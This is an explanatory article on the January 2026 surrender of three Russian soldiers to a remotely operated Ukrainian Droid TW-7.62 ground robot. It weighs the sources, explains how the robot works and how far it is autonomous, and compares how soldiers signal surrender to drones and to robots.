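# The surrender of three Russian soldiers to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, January 2026

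## What the video shows and what is known about the capture

On 27 January 2026, a video spread on social media showing three Russian soldiers surrendering to a Ukrainian ground robot armed with a machine gun. A human operator remotely controlled the robot, a Droid TW-7.62 from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. In the almost four years since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian soldiers had already surrendered to aerial drones. Surrender to an armed ground robot was much rarer, and the video became one of the most widely publicised cases. It raises practical and legal questions about how people can make their surrender understood to someone watching through a camera, when the law begins to protect them, and who then takes charge of the prisoners.

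### The footage

The video shows the courtyard of a rural house. Three men come out of the building one after another with their hands up. One of them appears to be covered in blood. They walk towards the robot, shed equipment and lie down in the snow in front of it. An aerial drone also seems to be watching them.

No single description includes all these details. *It’s just fantastic*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, mentions the courtyard and the snow, and attributes the recording to the robot's own camera. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* mentions the blood and the second drone, though its author, Tangermann, hedged both with "appears". *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front* (Hambling, 2026) also describes one man as bloodied, without the hedge.

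The accounts differ on how many soldiers removed their gear. Censor.NET described one soldier who took off his body armour right in front of the camera. According to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian*, the men approached one by one and removed their gear, which suggests that all three did so. Censor.NET wrote that the soldier was showing that he had no weapon and would not resist. That is reasonable, since a captor would worry about what a vest may hide, but it is the news site's interpretation of a silent act.

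Descriptions of the video end with the men on the ground. Censor.NET reported that they were waiting there for a Ukrainian evacuation team, but nobody has described the team's arrival. Nobody who wrote about the video reported that the robot fired its gun.

### Ground robots, remote control and prisoners of war

Ukrainian forces use ground robots (UGVs in most English reports, NRK in Ukrainian) mainly to take supplies to the front line and bring wounded soldiers back. Some lay or clear mines, and others carry explosives into a Russian position and blow up there. A smaller number have a gun turret. Hambling describes most of them as between a supermarket trolley and a golf cart in size. Ukrainian firms make nearly all of them.

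Ukraine was using ground robots routinely and on a large scale by the time of the surrender. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in January 2026, or over 200 a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *3rd Assault Brigade releases footage showing its ground robots in action* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade's robots reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes in a month, as much as 10,000 soldiers could carry at 20 kilograms each.

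The machines are also unreliable. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions four out of five fail to reach their destination because of Russian drones and rough ground, and a lost radio or satellite link can leave a robot useless. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis from the American research organisation RAND, predicts that ground robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, with infantry still doing the fighting. Even so, robots have played a growing part in captures. In October 2026 Kyiv said it had taken more than 250 prisoners in an operation that used robots behind Russian lines, along with armoured carriers full of explosives (Kottasová and Vlasova, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, 2026).

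A human operator decides where a remote-controlled robot goes and when it fires, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Several reports on the January video blurred this distinction. Euromaidan Press wrote of "an autonomous combat machine", apparently because the Droid has software that can find a target and keep it in view. Such software does part of a gunner's work, but that doesn't mean it decides whom to shoot, and the same article also described the robot as working under remote supervision. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua was more accurate in *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once*, which credited the capture to the robot's operator.

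Nothing published about the January capture points to an autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relayed a report on a test of weapons that do fit the definition of one. About two years earlier, a Ukrainian manufacturer had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack.

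The remaining terms come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. A soldier who is out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack him. A combatant in the enemy state's power is a prisoner of war, protected by the Third Geneva Convention. Custody is the captor's effective control over a prisoner, and it brings duties to protect and care for him. Feigned surrender means pretending to give up in order to attack. The law forbids it as perfidy when a soldier uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

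These protections depend on the captor respecting them. Human Rights Watch verified drone footage from earlier in the war that shows at least seven Ukrainian soldiers coming out of a dugout, removing their body armour and lying face down. Russian soldiers then opened fire on them. The Ukrainians' gestures were much like those in the courtyard. Human Rights Watch said such killings are expressly forbidden.

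### DevDroid's statement

DevDroid commented on the day the video spread. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* reproduces the company's short statement. DevDroid wrote that there had been no risk to Ukrainian fighters and that "the mission was completed remotely". It added, "The exchange fund has been replenished." The rest was closer to a slogan about modern warfare, with robots on the front line and people in safety.

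"Exchange fund" is the Ukrainian term for prisoners who can be swapped for Ukrainians held by Russia. The two countries have exchanged prisoners periodically, hundreds at a time, according to the British magazine Prospect, so capturing a Russian soldier does more for Ukraine than remove him from the front. Speaking about surrenders to drones that winter, Fedorov said every such prisoner was a chance to bring a Ukrainian defender home.

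The statement is good evidence that the robot was DevDroid's and that somebody operated it remotely. It is weaker evidence of how the mission was conducted, because DevDroid sells these machines, had an obvious interest in the story, and did not run the operation. Its director of research and development, Oleg Fedoryshyn, told Business Insider that the news had surprised him a little (*A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender*, 2026). According to the article, Ukrainian units don't give manufacturers full details of their operations. DevDroid may therefore have known little about the mission beyond what the video showed and what the unit chose to pass on.

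### Unit, place and date

DevDroid's statement, as published, named neither the unit nor the place. Both details come from Litnarovych's article for UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, which cited the outlet's unnamed sources. According to those sources, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade carried out the operation in the "Lyman direction", as the Ukrainian military calls the sector of the front named after a town in Donetsk region.

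Later reports repeated this with more confidence but without showing any new evidence. *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*, a later article by Khomenko for the same outlet, presented the brigade and the sector as part of what DevDroid had reported and no longer mentioned the unnamed sources. The Lowy Institute simply wrote "near Lyman". The three accounts seem to repeat a single claim rather than confirm it independently.

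The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* names the same brigade but gives a different location, Kharkiv region. The two versions may be compatible, since Lyman lies close to the boundary between the regions and a sector of the front can cross it. The Indian magazine may instead have confused the capture with an earlier one in July 2025, when the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade used robots and drones to take prisoners in Kharkiv region (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

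The brigade is a plausible candidate. Besides the 2025 operation, it said in December that an armed DevDroid robot had held one of its positions for 45 days. But that reputation also makes it an obvious guess. The attribution to the brigade and to the Lyman sector is probable, but it rests on anonymous sources at one outlet.

The video spread on 27 January. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault* and Khomenko both dated the capture to late January without giving a day, and both may have based this on when the video was published. The snow is consistent with January, but also with much of the winter before it.

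### Before and after the recording

Nobody has published an account of what drove the three men out of the house. The blood suggests that one of them had been wounded or had been close to someone who was, but it doesn't show whether the robot, an aerial drone, artillery or something else was responsible. Russian groups were hiding in buildings in the area at the time. On 23 January a different Ukrainian brigade reported that its officers had stormed a building in Lyman and detained a team of infiltrators (Khomenko, *Ukrainian Commanders Personally Storm Building, Capture Russian Infiltrators in Lyman*). It is not known whether the men in the courtyard had come there in the same way.

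No account by the robot's operator or any of the three prisoners has come to light. The closest is an interview about a different capture that winter, which is easy to confuse with this one. A platoon commander from the 131st Reconnaissance Battalion, call sign "Viter", described it in September 2026 in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (roughly, "They shouted so loudly that you could hear it far away"). His unit took four or five prisoners after a search that lasted almost a day. Scouts went through a village on foot, and one of them died in an exchange of fire. Bomber drones, attack drones and a ground robot with a heavy machine gun then struck the Russians for five to seven minutes, until they shouted that they wanted to surrender. The scouts were close enough to talk to them.

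Viter's story involves a different number of prisoners and a different unit from the January video, so it can't supply the details missing from the video. But it suggests how much a short clip might omit. If someone had released only the last minute of the operation Viter described, with the robot in view, viewers could have thought that a machine made the capture alone.

It is also unclear where Ukrainian infantry were in January. The Week wrote that Ukrainian personnel were not directly involved in the operation, which overlooks at least the operator. Fedoryshyn told Business Insider he suspected that soldiers were nearby and that aerial drones supported the mission. This was an informed guess, and his company would gain from the opposite answer. It also fits Censor.NET's mention of an evacuation team. DevDroid's claim of no risk may well be true for the approach to the house, where a hidden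 grenade would have destroyed only a machine. But either someone had to enter the courtyard to collect the prisoners, or the prisoners had to walk out of it.

That stretch can be deadly for the prisoners too. On 8 January a battalion of Ukraine's Rubizh brigade released a video of four Russians who had left a dugout to surrender to an aerial drone. A Russian drone struck them on the way, and two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026).

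DevDroid's line about the exchange fund implies that the three men from the courtyard reached Ukrainian custody alive. Their names, their Russian unit, the wounded man's treatment, where they were detained and whether they have been exchanged are not on the public record. Some of these gaps are normal, since neither side usually discloses how many prisoners it holds, Prospect noted, and Ukraine keeps them in camps at undisclosed locations, although it has often let foreign journalists tour a large one near Lviv.

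### Whether the robot gave orders aloud

Censor.NET wrote that the soldiers obeyed the operator's commands, and Euromaidan Press wrote that they were "effectively following all commands", but neither explained how the commands reached them. The operator may have used a loudspeaker on the robot, since spoken instructions were broadcast in similar operations. In July 2025 a ground robot broadcast a message to Russians in a trench, which The Philadelphia Inquirer rendered as "Surrender or die". The four men in the Rubizh video followed instructions from a loudspeaker on an aerial drone. According to dev.ua, Ukrainian border guards of the Hart brigade used a loudspeaker on a reconnaissance drone to tell Russian soldiers how to surrender. The dev.ua article ended with a reminder of the January capture that again credited the operator and mentioned no loudspeaker. This is weak evidence that there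 was none, because the reminder only repeated the site's earlier news item.

Other explanations fit the footage equally well. The drone overhead may have carried the speaker. If Fedoryshyn was right about soldiers nearby, one of them may have shouted. Or nobody may have given an order during the recording, and the reporters inferred commands from what the men did. Soldiers facing a machine gun hardly need to be told to raise their hands and lie down. Taking off body armour is more specific, and perhaps the best hint that someone had asked for it, but the Ukrainians in the Human Rights Watch footage did the same in front of human captors. A loudspeaker on the Droid is therefore unconfirmed, as is any other means by which the operator might have spoken to the three men.

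## How the robot works and who controls it

The machine in the courtyard, a Droid TW, combines equipment from two Ukrainian companies. Tank Bureau makes the NUMO, a tracked vehicle that can carry cargo or other equipment. DevDroid makes the gun turret and the electronics through which an operator steers and shoots. The number after the name gives the calibre of the machine gun in millimetres, so the TW-7.62 in the January video has a lighter gun than the older TW 12.7.

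### The vehicle, the gun and the cameras

According to the manufacturer's figures in *Ukraine creates NUMO ground drone, which can carry up to 300 kg* (Haladei, 2025), the NUMO has a top speed of 7 kilometres an hour, about a brisk walk, and a range of 25 kilometres, or 40 with extra batteries. It weighs up to 620 kilograms with its load and has a ground clearance of 23.5 centimetres. It is too slow to catch a soldier who changes his mind about surrendering and runs, but its gun can reach him while he stays in view, up to about a kilometre away according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW*.

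The gun is a KT-7.62, a Ukrainian variant of the PKT, a Soviet tank machine gun. A PKT has an electric trigger and no shoulder stock, which suits an unmanned turret. According to the ministry, robots in the Droid family carry between 480 and 1,000 rounds, depending on the configuration. At a PKT's usual rate of roughly 750 rounds a minute, continuous fire would use up even the larger load in less than a minute and a half.

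DevDroid's turrets began as trench weapons. In 2023 the Ukrainian military tested one that hid below ground level, rose 30 centimetres when its software detected a person, and alerted the operator, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine Testing AI-Controlled Gun Turret for Trench Warfare*. The ministry says the Droid TW had its first field tests that same year and was approved for the armed forces in December 2024. The first models had the 12.7 mm Browning gun, and the 7.62 mm version came later.

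The ministry also wrote that the work began with a request from "Ukrainian defenders", without naming a unit. Tangermann's article for Futurism said that a medical battalion had commissioned the Droid, but a medical battalion would be an unlikely buyer for an armed robot, and nothing in the ministry's or DevDroid's descriptions of the Droid supports the claim. Tangermann probably confused it with the Maul, a robot that DevDroid builds for evacuating the wounded, though this is unproven. dev.ua ended its report on the January capture by mentioning that the First Separate Medical Battalion had used a Maul to rescue a soldier 33 days after he was wounded.

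DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, described the optics of the company's robots in an interview with Militarnyi, *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. A daytime camera can pick out a soldier at up to 1,000 metres, a wide-angle camera shows the ground in front of the vehicle, and a thermal camera finds people at 600 to 700 metres. Militarnyi wrote that the thermal range depends on the weather. dev.ua's summary of the interview, *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets*, says the thermal camera works regardless of the weather. Militarnyi's version is easier to believe, since fog and heavy snow weaken thermal images too. The ministry gives longer ranges of 1.5 kilometres by day and one kilometre at night.

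The operator sees these pictures on a tablet and drives with the tablet or a gamepad. DevDroid's control unit, the Droid Box, can hold radio, mobile-phone and Starlink satellite connections open at the same time, according to a company press release reported in *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones* (Haladei, 2025). How far away the operator can sit depends on the link. The NUMO's main link is Wi-Fi, which reaches 1.5 kilometres, and the others are available on request. *Droid TW-12.7*, from the state arms exporter Spetstechnoexport, lists radio as standard for the TW 12.7, satellite as an option and a control radius of 5 kilometres. DevDroid hasn't said which link the January operator used, so the operator could have been in the next village or much farther away.

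The best available price is also for the TW 12.7, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* put at $26,000 to $29,000 in November 2025. A TW-7.62 probably costs about the same or slightly less, since it uses the same vehicle with a smaller gun. The turret is only part of that price. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ministry of Defense contracts Wolly remote weapon systems* reported that DevDroid's Wolly turret and its control panel together cost up to $10,000 under an earlier government contract.

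### From the camera image to the shot

In February 2026 soldiers of Ukraine's 32nd Separate Mechanised Brigade killed two Russians with a TW-7.62 from about 300 metres away. razomua.media's *Robot Droid TW-7.62 killed two Russian soldiers at 300 m* quotes DevDroid as saying that the operator "remotely detected an enemy target, fixed it and opened fire". Software does part of the detecting and fixing.

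The software can spot a person before the operator does. Poritskyi said one mode alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves and another looks for people. DevDroid trained the system on a large amount of combat footage. The New York Times reported in 2024, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that such alerts appear on screen as a box around a person or another possible target. The operator may also see the person first, or hear about him from the crew of an aerial drone.

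The two modes Poritskyi described detect only movement and people, although the EurAsian Times wrote that an earlier DevDroid turret marked people as friendly or hostile. The operator therefore has to decide whether the person inside the box is a Russian soldier and whether he is still fighting.

The software then locks on to one object in the picture and tracks it by finding it again in each new frame, so that the aim can follow a person who moves. Published descriptions of the Droid do not make clear whether the operator picks the object or confirms one the software has proposed. In 2024 the Wolly could lock on to a target up to 1,000 metres away, but DevDroid was still developing the ability to track and hit a moving one. The company's specification for the TW-7.62 now includes tracking.

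The ballistic computer then corrects the aim for the bullet's fall and any movement of the target. In *t* seconds of flight, a bullet drops by roughly ½*gt*², where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and a person crossing the line of fire at speed *v* moves *vt*. A PKT bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres. In that time it falls almost 80 centimetres, and a man jogging at 3 metres per second moves 1.2 metres, so the computer has to raise the barrel and aim it ahead of him. At a kilometre, the flight takes around two seconds and the drop is well over ten metres.

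A fuller calculation would include wind, air temperature and the tilt of the vehicle, but DevDroid's specification doesn't list the inputs. The computer doesn't choose the target, and its calculation is the same whether the person targeted is holding a rifle or surrendering.

In the New York Times report, the makers of such turrets said they didn't allow the gun to fire until a person pressed a button. DevDroid's co-founder Oleg Prots has likewise said that the operator should fire the final shot after receiving the information the software has gathered.

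Operating the robot takes skill, even with a gamepad. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology (*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026) that not every aerial drone pilot can sit down and run a ground-robot mission, because there are far more obstacles on the ground and the operator has to understand the terrain.

### How far "autonomous" is accurate

Euromaidan Press called the January robot an autonomous combat machine and, in the same article, listed what its software does on its own: detect targets, lock on to them and track them. DevDroid's specification, as dev.ua reported it, lists the same three functions, though dev.ua's English text calls locking on "capture". Neither list includes firing or driving.

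In March 2026, DevDroid announced that a TW-7.62 had helped repel a Russian assault, and several outlets covered the news. One report added engagement to the list of the software's functions: Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault*, credited it with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Militarnyi and Konyk, in *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault*, both listed "detection, acquisition and tracking" instead.

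Acquisition is another word for the lock. Engagement normally means shooting, and a robot that shot by itself would be an autonomous weapon. But Khomenko's own article says that soldiers from a unit called Disney Squad operated the robot, and razomua.media's *Droid TW‑7.62 by DevDroid repelled an assault* also mentions an operator from that unit. Khomenko's wording is most likely loose, so it is weak evidence that the robot fires by itself.

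The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, contains the same error. It says of a TW 12.7 that "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". An AI wrote that summary, according to its label. According to the Ukrainian corps that used the robot, aerial drones spotted the enemy, and the operator then received a signal and fired the machine gun.

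The Droid in the courtyard may have had even less automation than DevDroid's specification suggests. The defence ministry says autonomous target acquisition requires additional equipment, and nobody has said whether this robot had it. It is also uncertain how far the robot can drive itself. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026) cites the developer as saying the TW 12.7 uses elements of AI to move autonomously. RAND describes the autonomy of Ukrainian ground robots more modestly, as help with particular tasks such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions.

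It would be technically easy to let the robot fire without a human. In 2023 Poritskyi described his company's mission as training turrets to kill Russian soldiers "without human participation". Prots later said that full autonomy posed no problem for DevDroid's turrets but raised "a lot of legal conflicts", beginning with who would answer for shooting a friendly soldier. Ukraine also prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal. The division of work between operator and robot in January 2026 may not last, because DevDroid can send new features to its robots remotely, as its research director said in an interview summarised by Charter 97 (2026).

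DevDroid described the January mission as remote, although it had a commercial reason to advertise a robot that worked alone. Everything the manufacturer has published about the TW-7.62 is consistent with a remote-controlled robot whose software can help to find and follow targets.

### Endurance and the 45-day position

At top speed, a NUMO would use up its 25-kilometre range in just over three and a half hours. Robots use much less power when standing still. DevDroid claims up to 120 hours of stationary operation for the Droid NW 40, a related robot with a grenade launcher, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine’s DevDroid Unveils Droid NW 40 UGV* (2026). Another vehicle with a DevDroid turret, the Tanchik, can drive for about an hour and 40 minutes or keep watch for up to 48 hours, according to dev.ua's *The Tanchik Droid 12.7 NRC has become available for "e-Bals"*.

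The best-known field evidence comes from a TW 12.7 used by the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, the unit that probably made the January capture. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reported that the robot had been on combat duty for 45 consecutive days and had stopped every Russian attempt to break through, while its operators sat in a secure shelter. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps later said the operator was about 10 kilometres away.

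The robot left its position every two days for servicing by a crew about 4 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Charter 97's summary of a Business Insider interview with the commander of the brigade's ground-robot company NC13, call sign "Makar". Servicing took around four hours at first, and two once the unit had bought more batteries. If those hours cover the whole absence, the robot was away 4 to 8 per cent of the time. It also moved between positions when the command post asked. It is unclear who or what covered the gaps, although Makar said that only the robot had been present at the position.

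Aerial drones kept watch and showed the operator where the enemy was, and a crew recharged and reloaded the robot more than 20 times if the crew kept to the schedule, so "held a position alone for 45 days" is too strong. The first report, in November 2025, used the plural "deployments" for operations that lasted a month and a half. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line for 45 days* reported that the robot was deployed daily, which sounds more like a series of shifts than an unbroken stay.

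The date of the operation is also uncertain. Washington Technology places it in the summer of 2025, but Charter 97 dates the founding of NC13 to September. The soldiers may have started the work before their company formally existed, or one of the dates may be wrong.

All these accounts trace back to the unit or to DevDroid, and both gain from the story. The unit raises money from the public for its robots. It didn't reveal the location, and the reports don't give the number or strength of the attacks. The servicing routine is the most credible part, because it makes the feat less impressive and roughly matches the 48 hours claimed for the Tanchik. It suggests that a Droid could wait outside a house for a day or more before anyone came out. It is unknown whether the one in January did so.

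### When the equipment fails in front of surrendering soldiers

The robot's operator could see the three surrendering men in the courtyard only while the equipment worked. RAND notes that the operator of a ground robot needs a constant link, which jamming, bad weather or terrain can break. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reported that Starlink has given Ukrainian operators steadier connections than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Starlink was still "not impervious" and that Russia was working with China on ways to block it.

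If the link fails completely, a gun that needs the operator's command won't fire. This is the safer way to fail, but the soldiers in front of the robot can't tell that nobody is watching. They might stay lying in the snow, in view of their own side's aerial drones, less than three weeks after a Russian drone struck four men on their way to surrender. Or they might get up, look for shelter and pick up a rifle. When the video returned, the operator would see armed men close to the robot and could reasonably conclude that the surrender had been a trick. DevDroid's published descriptions don't specify whether a Droid that loses contact stops, waits or drives back.

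A slow link is more dangerous than a dead one in one respect, because the operator can still shoot. Suppose the picture arrives half a second late, the operator takes another half second to react, the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the gun and the bullet flies for 0.4 seconds. A soldier could drop his weapon and raise his hands during those 1.5 seconds and still be hit by a burst meant for an armed man. Only the flight time comes from the gun, and real delays will vary with the connection. A rifleman in the courtyard would also need time to react, but he would see the soldier without a video delay.

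An operator who zooms in far enough to see whether a man is holding a grenade loses sight of most of the yard. The men in January came out one after another, so a close view of the first could have missed what the third was doing in the doorway. The wide-angle camera helps with this, and so would the aerial drone that seems to have been overhead. Tracking could make this worse if the operator left it locked on one man while another, out of view, was trying to show he was unarmed.

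Mud is a less immediate danger, because a Droid stuck in it can still watch and shoot. But it can't follow prisoners or lead them away, so they may have to cross the most exposed ground without it.

An attack on the robot also endangers anyone lying in front of it. In the March battle, Russian artillery tried to destroy a TW-7.62. According to DevDroid, the robot survived and kept firing, but anyone in the open beside it might have been killed. The same robot had earlier destroyed two Russian drones that were lying in wait near a road. Hitting a drone in flight is much harder, and in 2024 developers were still working on software for it. If a Russian drone knocked out the robot, any surviving prisoners would be left between the two armies with no captor in sight, dependent on whatever the crew of a Ukrainian aerial drone could tell them.

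## How soldiers and a remote operator communicate a surrender

More than three years before the January capture, Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to an aerial drone. They did not cover ground robots, but the steps are much the same. Someone offers or demands surrender, the soldier signals that he accepts, the operator acknowledges the signal, and the soldier disarms and makes his way to Ukrainian troops. The two sides can misunderstand each other at every step, and often neither can speak to the other.

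### The "I Want to Live" procedure

Ukraine launched the "I Want to Live" programme in September 2022 so that Russian soldiers could arrange their surrender in advance. A soldier contacts a handler by phone, website or messaging app and agrees a time and place. 19FortyFive (2022) reported that Ukraine had counted more than 3,500 early calls. Many of these calls were not surrenders. According to the Lieber Institute's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), some callers only wanted to know how to surrender if they ever needed to. Russia blocked the phone numbers and threatened to punish anyone who made contact.

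On 12 December 2022, the Ukrainian armed forces released a Russian-language video in which three men in uniform demonstrate how to surrender to a drone. They arrange the meeting through the hotline, look at the drone when it arrives and raise their hands, Government Technology reported. The drone then moves up and down a few metres and sets off at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops, according to a description quoted in *How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022). If its battery runs low, it returns to base, and the men wait where they are and greet a replacement drone in the same way. When they reach the Ukrainian soldiers, they lie face down to be searched, Business Insider reported.

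The operator acknowledges a surrender by moving the drone up and down. Without this signal, a man with his hands up can't tell whether anyone is watching. But a drone also changes height in a gust of wind, or when its operator wants a better view, and a soldier who has never seen the video might think it is getting into position to drop a grenade.

Changing drones can also cause confusion, because the second drone's operator has to know that the Russian soldier has already surrendered. Repeating the signal helps, as long as the operator of the next drone to arrive is expecting a prisoner.

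### Signals without an appointment

An appointment removes much of the doubt because each side expects the other, but many later surrenders to drones were not arranged in advance. In December 2025 Ukrainian drone operators saw signs in the windows of a house with a request to take someone prisoner, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026). An operator passed on instructions, and soldiers later detained the Russian inside. Russians also held up a cardboard sign to a ground robot in July 2025, according to *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*. Such a sign is clearly deliberate, and a soldier can show it without leaving cover, though he could also use it as bait.

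Operators have also made the offer in writing, but a soldier can mistake a note dropped from a drone for a grenade. Funker530's *Drone Drops Instructions For Surrender To Russian Soldier* describes a man who ran behind a wrecked tank when he saw something fall. He picked the object up, threw it away in case it was a delayed explosive, and picked it up again before he found the message. He then nodded to the drone and followed it. Business Insider's *Video shows a Russian soldier surrendering by following written instructions* (2024) may describe the same video, but says the man already had his hands up when the note fell. If the video is the same and this detail is right, he ran for cover after he had surrendered, which an operator could have mistaken for a change of mind.

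Gestures are harder to read when a soldier is trying to say more than "I surrender". On 9 May 2023, a Russian conscript named Ruslan Anitin appealed to a Mavic quadcopter from a trench while other drones dropped small explosives on him. A Ukrainian colonel ordered his men to try to take him alive, according to DroneXL (2023), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Boing Boing (2023), apparently writing about the same man, published an interpretation of his gestures by the spokesman for "I Want to Live". Anitin made a pleading motion and seemed to offer to tear the insignia from his shoulder. When the operator dropped a note asking him to follow the drone, he pointed to himself and shook his head. This could have meant that he refused, was afraid to go or hadn't understood. He eventually followed the drone, so treating the gesture as a final refusal would have been a fatal mistake.

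A soldier's signals can also change within minutes. Kyiv Post described a video, which it could not verify, of a Russian throwing bits of metal from a damaged vehicle at a drone before he raised his hands and walked towards Ukrainian positions. A wounded man may be unable to make the standard gesture of raising both hands, for example if his arm is broken. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine’s 31st Brigade* describes a soldier already injured by a first strike. If a man is lying still, an operator watching from the air may not be able to tell whether he is unconscious, dead or waiting.

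Disarming can be hard to interpret because a soldier has to touch his weapons to discard them. A rifle thrown into the snow is easy to see, but on a small screen, a soldier opening a buckle on his vest looks much like one reaching for a grenade. During the walk, a prisoner who dives into a ditch may be trying to escape, or he may equally have heard another drone.

### What a loudspeaker changes

A loudspeaker lets the operator reach people who can't see the drone, such as men in a cellar, and tell them what to do and in what order. Ukraine's 63rd Brigade used a recording that said, "Surrender and you will live. Drop your weapons and follow the drone", according to Ukrinform's *Drone carrying loudspeaker helps Ukrainian unit capture Russian soldier*. The recording also told the soldier that this was his last chance. In a video from March 2026, four soldiers complied with the instruction "Raise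 your hands and follow us", according to Charter 97's *Drones And Robots Are Taking Russians Captive En Masse* (2026). That instruction didn't mention weapons, so someone who followed it exactly could have arrived with a rifle on his back.

In February 2026 the 158th Separate Mechanised Brigade captured five Russians in the northern border area with the help of a loudspeaker drone. Hromadske's *Two Russian soldiers surrender, convince three others in Kharkiv Oblast* quotes the broadcast at length. The brigade told the hidden men that it knew where they were and would destroy their shelter in an hour. It said the groups that had moved with them the day before were dead, but the men would live and go home to their families if they surrendered.

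Two prisoners, call signs "Horets" (Highlander) and "Khirurh" (Surgeon), then told the others that they were safe and that the rest would be torn apart if they stayed. Three more men came out. In Hromadske's account, the first two were already prisoners when the brigade broadcast its ultimatum, whereas ArmyInform's *A Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker captured five occupiers* credits the loudspeaker with their capture too. Soldiers have good reason to distrust an enemy's promise, but a voice they recognise is evidence that at least one man surrendered and lived, though it is weaker evidence that he was speaking freely.

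Over two days near Pokrovsk in July 2026, the 425th Separate Assault Regiment shelled Russian positions with mortars and then used a large quadcopter to broadcast an order to surrender, 24 Канал reported. Three men followed the quadcopter to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers bandaged them and gave them water.

The article calls the device on the quadcopter a loudspeaker in one place and a microphone in another. It was almost certainly a loudspeaker, which carries sound in only one direction, so the men near Pokrovsk could hear the operator but could answer only through gestures and movement. They couldn't ask whether the route had mines, or explain that one of them was unable to walk. For more than an hour, the 158th Brigade's hidden men couldn't ask anything either.

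Russian forces say they have found a way round this. In July 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reported a claim by a drone platoon commander, Andrei Morozov, that his unit had dropped radios set to its own frequency to Ukrainians who had laid down their weapons. A month earlier the state news agency RIA Novosti had quoted an unnamed platoon commander in the 589th Guards Motor Rifle Regiment, who said that a Ukrainian soldier in a hopeless position had raised his hands and a Russian drone had escorted him to Russian lines. The commander also said that drones regularly dropped leaflets calling on Ukrainians to surrender.

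These are state media claims, and neither report names a prisoner or gives a date for the capture. The method is plausible because it needs only an ordinary drone and a radio, but a Ukrainian soldier might not trust the offer, given killings like the one Human Rights Watch verified.

### A ground robot compared with an aerial drone

An overhead drone's camera can show a whole courtyard and the men leaving by the back door. A Droid's camera is close to the ground, so a wall or a snowbank can block its view, and the robot in the 45-day operation depended on drones overhead. But the low camera can look through a doorway and show a man's hands and chest from the front, while a drone directly above him might show little more than a helmet.

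The weapons also put different pressures on the operator. An FPV drone, which the operator flies through a camera on its nose, usually attacks by exploding against its target, so it can strike only once. It can threaten a soldier only while it is in the air. A machine gun can cover several men for hours, and the operator can fire a warning burst without using up the weapon. Soldiers who hear it may also surrender before they see what is firing it. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor described Russians who gave up when they heard a machine gun nearby.

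The robot can operate for much longer than a drone. The Mavic 3's manufacturer gives a maximum flight time of 46 minutes, which wind, cold or a loudspeaker would shorten. At 4 kilometres an hour, a prisoner needs 75 minutes to walk 5 kilometres, so the escort would take at least two drones. Ukrainian units do pass prisoners from one drone to another. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* describes an FPV drone leading a man out of a line of trees before a Mavic took over the surveillance. A Droid can wait for a day or more and then keep up with a walking prisoner, as long as the ground is good enough.

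An aerial drone is a better guide for a surrendering soldier than a ground robot because it is much faster and ditches don't stop it. But if he collapses, a ground robot can sometimes carry him, which a small quadcopter can't do. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reported DevDroid's claim that a TW 12.7 had carried a captured Russian to the rear.

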